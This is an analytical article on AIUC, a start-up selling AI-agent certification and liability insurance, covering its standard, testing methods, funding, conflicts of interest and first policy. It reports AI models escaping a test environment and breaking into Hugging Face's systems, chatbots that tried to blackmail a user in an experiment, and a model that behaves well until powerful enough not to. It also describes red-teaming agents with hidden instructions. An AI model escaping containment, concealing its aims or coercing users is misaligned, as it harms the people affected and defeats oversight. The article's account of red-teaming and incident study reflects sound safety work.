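Having capital at risk doesn't guarantee strict standards either. CSIS cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors respond that some of these insurers do much better than others. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the market, measured by claims as a share of premiums, grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 during the ransomware wave that followed. But an insurer can get good results by choosing safer customers, which does nothing to make the riskier ones safer. AIUC's arrangement reduces the conflict of interest, but publishing failure rates and claims would be a stronger check than the commission alone.

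### Catastrophic and existential losses

Insurance works best when losses are limited and mostly independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' accidents. Three companies supply over 80% of the foundation models that businesses use. A fault in one model could cause thousands of claims on the same day, much as the Charleston fire did. Kvist admitted that nobody knows how large the rarest AI losses might be. He proposes the cap and government backstop that he admires in the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear accidents.

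The Act provides less support for this than Kvist implies. Private insurance supplies only about $500 million of the roughly $16 billion available after an accident, and the rest comes from charges on all the other reactor operators. If damages exceed that total, Congress has promised to consider what to do but hasn't guaranteed payment. No backstop exists yet for AI, and CSIS points out that the United States has around a hundred commercial reactors in known places, while foundation models are part of millions of business processes.

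Insurers can protect themselves in the meantime by excluding shared failures. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors recommend this for losses that originate in the foundation model, including made-up answers. Such an exclusion might keep insurers solvent, but it would remove coverage for one of the failures buyers most want to insure against. It could also restart the arguments over old policies, because it's often hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the vendor's software around it.

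A cap with a backstop could ensure that victims receive money, but it does less for prevention. Weil argues that an insurer has little reason to charge for a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway, so extreme risks barely affect the premium. He wants compulsory insurance for the losses that private capital can cover and public oversight of the rest.

No insurance policy can compensate anyone for human extinction, but the founders argue that preventing smaller catastrophes also makes the largest ones less likely. An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better containment would have prevented an ordinary, insurable break-in, and Weil notes that the gravest scenarios would involve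 the same kind of failure. The argument is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, since it might cause no insurance claims before then.

A more immediate difficulty is that insurance has much less potential to reduce harm from small risks and product accidents, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a paper by AIUC's own researcher. Trout reasons that customers and courts already push companies to be careful about these risks. He sees the most potential in insuring against catastrophes that hurt third parties, preferably with one specialist insurer covering the few leading AI developers. He doesn't expect that to happen unless governments intervene, probably by making the insurance compulsory. AIUC started instead with voluntary cover for smaller risks, such as a company's AI agent issuing the wrong refund.

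## The July 2025 launch: product, money, team and advisers

On 23 July 2025, AIUC announced a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, liability insurance, and $15 million in funding. It had already released the standard and tested agents for at least one customer, but the insurance was at an earlier stage than the announcement suggested.

### AIUC-1 as released

AIUC-1 sorts the risks of AI agents into six categories: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, a guide from Open Cybersecurity for companies in Latin America, describes what falls under each. Data and privacy covers leaks of customers' data and training on it without permission. Security covers attempts by outsiders to take control of an agent, for example by hiding instructions in text it will read. Safety covers harmful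 output. Reliability covers made-up answers and unauthorised actions, and would include Moffatt's bereavement fare. Accountability covers the vendor's own management, such as who approves changes and how it plans to respond to a failure. Society covers cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Insurance Journal reported that AIUC-1 builds on three existing frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the American standards agency NIST, is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing AI risks. The EU AI Act is a law that places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. ATLAS, from the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques attackers use against AI systems. AIUC turned this material into auditable requirements for agents.

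Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC's consultations with more than 500 people had caused little argument, partly because under much of AIUC-1, vendors disclose what they do and the buyer decides whether it is acceptable. A hospital and a clothes shop can read the same report on how an agent handles data and reach different decisions. This makes agreement easier, but the hospital can't tell from a certificate alone whether the agent is safe enough for patients.

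Kvist told Orrick that AIUC planned its quarterly revisions because security standards may go five or ten years between updates, which he considered much too slow for AI.

### How AIUC tests an agent

Kvist told VentureBeat that testers try thousands of times to make a customer-support agent say something racist, pay an undeserved refund or leak another customer's data. In the later podcast interview, he said the attacks come from AIUC's database of incidents, which includes both the Air Canada case and research findings, such as chatbots that tried to blackmail a user in an experiment. AIUC sorts the incidents by type of harm and method of attack, then lists the safeguards and tests that each one calls for.

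One safeguard against made-up answers is a groundedness filter, which checks whether the agent's reply is supported by the documents it is supposed to use. An auditor can look in the vendor's code to confirm that the filter exists. The red team then tries to get false answers past it, because it may not work.

Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*, which accompanies a launch interview with Kvist, reports that customers' most frequent requests included a "kill switch". This would let them immediately stop an agent that behaves strangely. AIUC's audit checks whether someone can pause the agent, shut it down or confine it to a closed environment.

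A certificate lasts a year, and the vendor must agree to new technical tests each quarter. Dattani said AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours of staff time to gather its evidence. The smallest customer had two or three employees when it started, and AIUC helped it put the required safeguards in place.

The certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which product to certify and which tools and data to include. A company that sells a support chatbot and a coding agent could certify only the chatbot and put the certificate on its home page. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that vendors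 can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

As a partial remedy, AIUC was experimenting by November 2025 with certificates for a single deployment, such as one bank's support agent working under that bank's own policies. The bank would learn much more from such a certificate than from a general one, but each new customer would require another round of testing.

### The insurance on offer

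The launch reports describe the cover in broad terms. VentureBeat mentions data breaches, discriminatory hiring, intellectual-property infringement and incorrect automated decisions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* puts the limit at $50 million in losses and repeats AIUC's claim that "the world's most trusted insurers", which AIUC didn't name, backed the policies.

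Insurance Journal wrote that AIUC "offers" liability cover, but Kvist used the future tense with VentureBeat, which said the company was still developing its partnerships with insurers. In November, Dattani was still saying that AIUC would become a managing general agent. The $50 million was therefore probably a limit that insurers had agreed to or discussed, not the size of a policy anyone had bought.

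Dattani also described a type of policy that could pay faster. The insurer and the vendor would agree in advance on an event, such as the agent acting outside its intended role, and on a fixed sum of perhaps $1 million. If the event happened, the insurer would pay without waiting for a court to decide who was liable. However, the sum may not match the loss. A vendor that owed its customer $3 million would still have to find the other $2 million.

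Goldman reports that Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent liability insurance by 2030. Kvist or Goldman probably mixed up two figures. The founders' own essay used $500 billion as a forecast of all business spending on AI in 2030, and insurance is unlikely to cost as much as all the AI it covers. Cyber insurance, by comparison, brings in around $15 billion in premiums a year.

### Nat Friedman and the $15 million

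Friedman was running GitHub in 2021 when it introduced Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman's customers were "wary of adopting it" because of the intellectual-property risks. Copilot was trained on public code, so a customer who accepted a suggestion might unknowingly copy someone else's work. Friedman had spent a couple of years looking for a start-up that would insure AI before he met AIUC.

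According to Kvist, Friedman said after a 90-minute pitch meeting that he wanted to invest. He led the round in June 2025 through NFDG, the fund he ran with Daniel Gross. By the time AIUC announced the round, he had joined the new Superintelligence Labs at Meta, which develops foundation models. Konrad noted that Meta was reportedly buying a large stake in Friedman's fund and could become an indirect shareholder in AIUC. This would give Meta a financial interest in AIUC but not necessarily any influence, because investors in a fund don't normally control the companies it invests in.

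The other firms listed as backers in the launch announcement were Emergence and Terrain. It also listed Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and unnamed former chief information security officers of Google Cloud and MongoDB. Konrad also names Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, as a backer, and Cosmos Institute names Cosmos Ventures. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told his listeners that he had joined the seed round.

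Preqin, a data vendor, values AIUC at $57.43 million after the investment, but the launch announcement gave no valuation to check this against. If Preqin's figure is right and the whole $15 million bought new shares, the investors received about 26% of the company.

According to Gallin, AIUC also said that this was the largest seed round in insurance history. The evidence supports only "one of the largest". The claim may be true before adjusting for inflation, since two of the best-known earlier rounds, by the home insurer Lemonade in 2015 and the small-business insurer Next Insurance in 2016, were $13 million each. But Lemonade's round was worth between $17 million and $18 million in 2025 dollars, more than AIUC raised. The record also depends on what each company chose to call a seed round.

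### Staff, contributors and customers

AIUC was very small. Emergence's jobs page lists one to ten employees, and the reports by Goldman, VentureBeat and Insurance Journal name no staff except the three founders. Most of the other people and organisations associated with AIUC were outside the company. They advised on the standard, paid for certification or owned shares, and several did more than one of these.

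| Person or organisation | Role | Other tie | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Bautista, Orrick | Helped create AIUC-1 | AIUC is a client of his law firm | Orrick |
| PwC | Helped develop and check the standard | None reported at launch | VentureBeat |
| Ada and Cognition | Early customers | Technical contributors to AIUC-1 | The Cognitive Revolution |
| Jason Clinton | Contributor to AIUC-1 | Anthropic's deputy security chief | Open Cybersecurity |
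| Sanmi Koyejo, Stanford | Contributor to AIUC-1 | Co-wrote the 2026 report with Kvist and Dattani | Open Cybersecurity |
| Cristian Trout | Policy research consultant | Writes articles with the founders | Lawfare |

Ada, which makes customer-support agents, is the best example of how certification could help a vendor in 2025. Kvist said AIUC's independent tests helped Ada win a contract with one of the five largest social media companies. He didn't name the buyer, and the buyer hasn't publicly confirmed how much the tests mattered.

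VentureBeat also credits academics at MIT, but neither Dattani's November list of contributors nor Open Cybersecurity's includes anyone from there. Dattani instead mentioned researchers at Stanford and the University of Illinois, along with companies that sell AI testing and safeguards. These companies know a lot about how agents fail, but they also stand to gain if the standard requires products like theirs.

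Open Cybersecurity's statement that more than 100 security chiefs from Fortune 500 companies "built AIUC-1" can't be true of the original version. Dattani said in November 2025, four months after the release, that AIUC had "just launched" its group of corporate security and risk leaders. The security chiefs could have influenced later revisions, and some may have been among the people consulted earlier.

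### What "independent" can mean

To explain the need for outside testing, Kvist told Goldman, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." Toyota does crash its own cars, and American law lets manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety rules. But buyers can also look up ratings from the government and from an institute funded by insurers, and Toyota doesn't pay either for a good rating.

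Vendors don't write their own test results, so AIUC is independent of them in that sense, but it is much less independent of the AI industry. Kvist used to work for Anthropic, Mann owns shares in AIUC, and Clinton helps with the standard. AIUC treats its connection to Anthropic as a selling point. Its description in a KPMG press release includes the phrase "Founded by experts from Anthropic", although Kvist is the only one of the three founders whose published biography includes a job there.

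This matters even if Anthropic isn't a customer. Many agents run on models from a few developers, and AIUC-1 has to divide the work of preventing failures between those developers and the vendors that build on their models. Requiring vendors to retest their agents after every model update would put little burden on Anthropic, while refusing to certify agents unless the model's developer published detailed test results would put more on it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has pushed for either rule, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it has. Kvist acknowledged that AIUC made "judgment calls" on the most disputed part of the standard.

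Customers' involvement creates a similar problem. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard* (2025) reports that UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, became a founding technical contributor to the standard in November 2025. By August 2026, AIUC had named UiPath in a job advertisement as one of the companies it worked with. It would be foolish to write a standard without vendors, because they know which safeguards work in practice, but they also have an obvious reason to prefer requirements they already meet.

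AIUC's help with safeguards is harder to defend. When it helps a tiny start-up install a filter and then tests the filter, it is partly checking its own work. For this reason, American law bars the auditors of public companies from designing the financial information systems they audit.

The founders' main answer is that their income would suffer if certified agents caused large claims. This addresses lax certification in general, but not ownership. They have a better answer on the content of the standard: buyers also help write it. Dattani named JPMorgan Chase and the software company Confluent as participants. A bank that uses agents has good reason to object to weak rules, since it may bear the losses. By February 2026 about 100 security leaders were meeting every six weeks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). They can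 argue against a weak requirement, but AIUC still publishes the standard and decides who passes.

AIUC has also brought in outside auditors since the launch. One of them, Schellman, collects evidence and writes reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, lists five others besides itself. This means that a second party reviews vendors' documents. But Zeltser notes that AIUC accredits these auditors itself, whereas SOC 2 is backed by the American accountants' professional body. He also notes that vendors can choose their own auditor, and cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, tests agents, certifies them and sells the insurance.

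Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists both AIUC and Ralston among the funders of AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of the most advanced models. AIUC sells audits and would benefit if they became normal, though its founders may well support them on principle, and AVERI has many other donors.

In September 2026 the founders proposed a different arrangement for the largest developers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) suggests that these companies form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. The reviewers wouldn't be independent, but because each would have to help pay for the others' accidents, they could be stricter than an outsider with no money at stake, unless they all preferred to go easy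 on one another.

### The reaction among start-up founders

Konrad asked AIUC's early supporters and other AI founders what they thought of the plan. Their answers ranged from optimism to the complaint that certification was a "new racket" that start-ups would have to pay for. These answers are weak evidence of how common each opinion was, because they came from a journalist's round of messages that deliberately included existing AIUC supporters.

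Labenz told the founders about Andrew Lee, whose start-up Tasklet makes a general-purpose agent and sponsored the podcast. Lee said that the agent had behaved well so far but that he would buy insurance anyway, if only to show it to large customers. A founder with two employees and a five-figure certification bill could reasonably see the same purchase as just a fee for selling to banks. Whether it is more than that depends on how much the testing reduces failures, and AIUC hadn't published enough results for a founder to judge.

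### What followed the launch

The first policy AIUC publicised came in February 2026, seven months after the launch, and was for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. TBPN Digest, summarising an interview with Kvist, says the policy covered financial losses from made-up answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice, and that established insurers held the risk. The insurers' role supports AIUC's promise that they would put up the money. Kvist presented the policy as the first for any AI agent, which suggests that AIUC had sold none when it launched.

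Whether the ElevenLabs policy was the first in the world depends on whether Munich Re's older cover for AI models counts. AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone* makes a narrower claim that is easier to accept, that ElevenLabs was the first company with a live policy backed by AIUC-1 certification. TBPN Digest is a rough summary that calls Friedman "Freeman" and UiPath "UIP". Neither AgentInsured nor TBPN Digest gives the insurer's name, the premium or the limit, so outsiders can't compare the policy with the $50 million that Coverager reported at the launch.

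Kvist said he expected to lose money at first while AIUC collected data on AI risks. This is common in a new type of insurance, but it makes early prices a poor guide to the real risk, because a low premium may only reflect that AIUC and its insurers are willing to accept losses to win customers.

There is some evidence that AIUC has kept revising the standard. Zeltser writes that AIUC-1 maps to a list of the ten main risks for AI agents from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP published that list in December 2025, so AIUC must have updated its material at least once after the launch. A dated list of each quarter's changes would better test the original promise.

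By September 2026 AIUC had reportedly raised $40 million. The figure comes from *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a short commentary by a governance adviser in Sydney, which cites an interview with Kvist on the technology podcast Latent Space. Neely doesn't say whether the $40 million was a new round, which would bring the total to at least $55 million, or the total since the company began, which would mean AIUC had raised $25 million since its seed round. He names no investors and gives no valuation.

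Neely also repeats the idea that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage, four times the highest limit reported at AIUC's launch. More money from investors wouldn't be enough to raise that limit, because insurers pay the claims and would have to agree to the increase.
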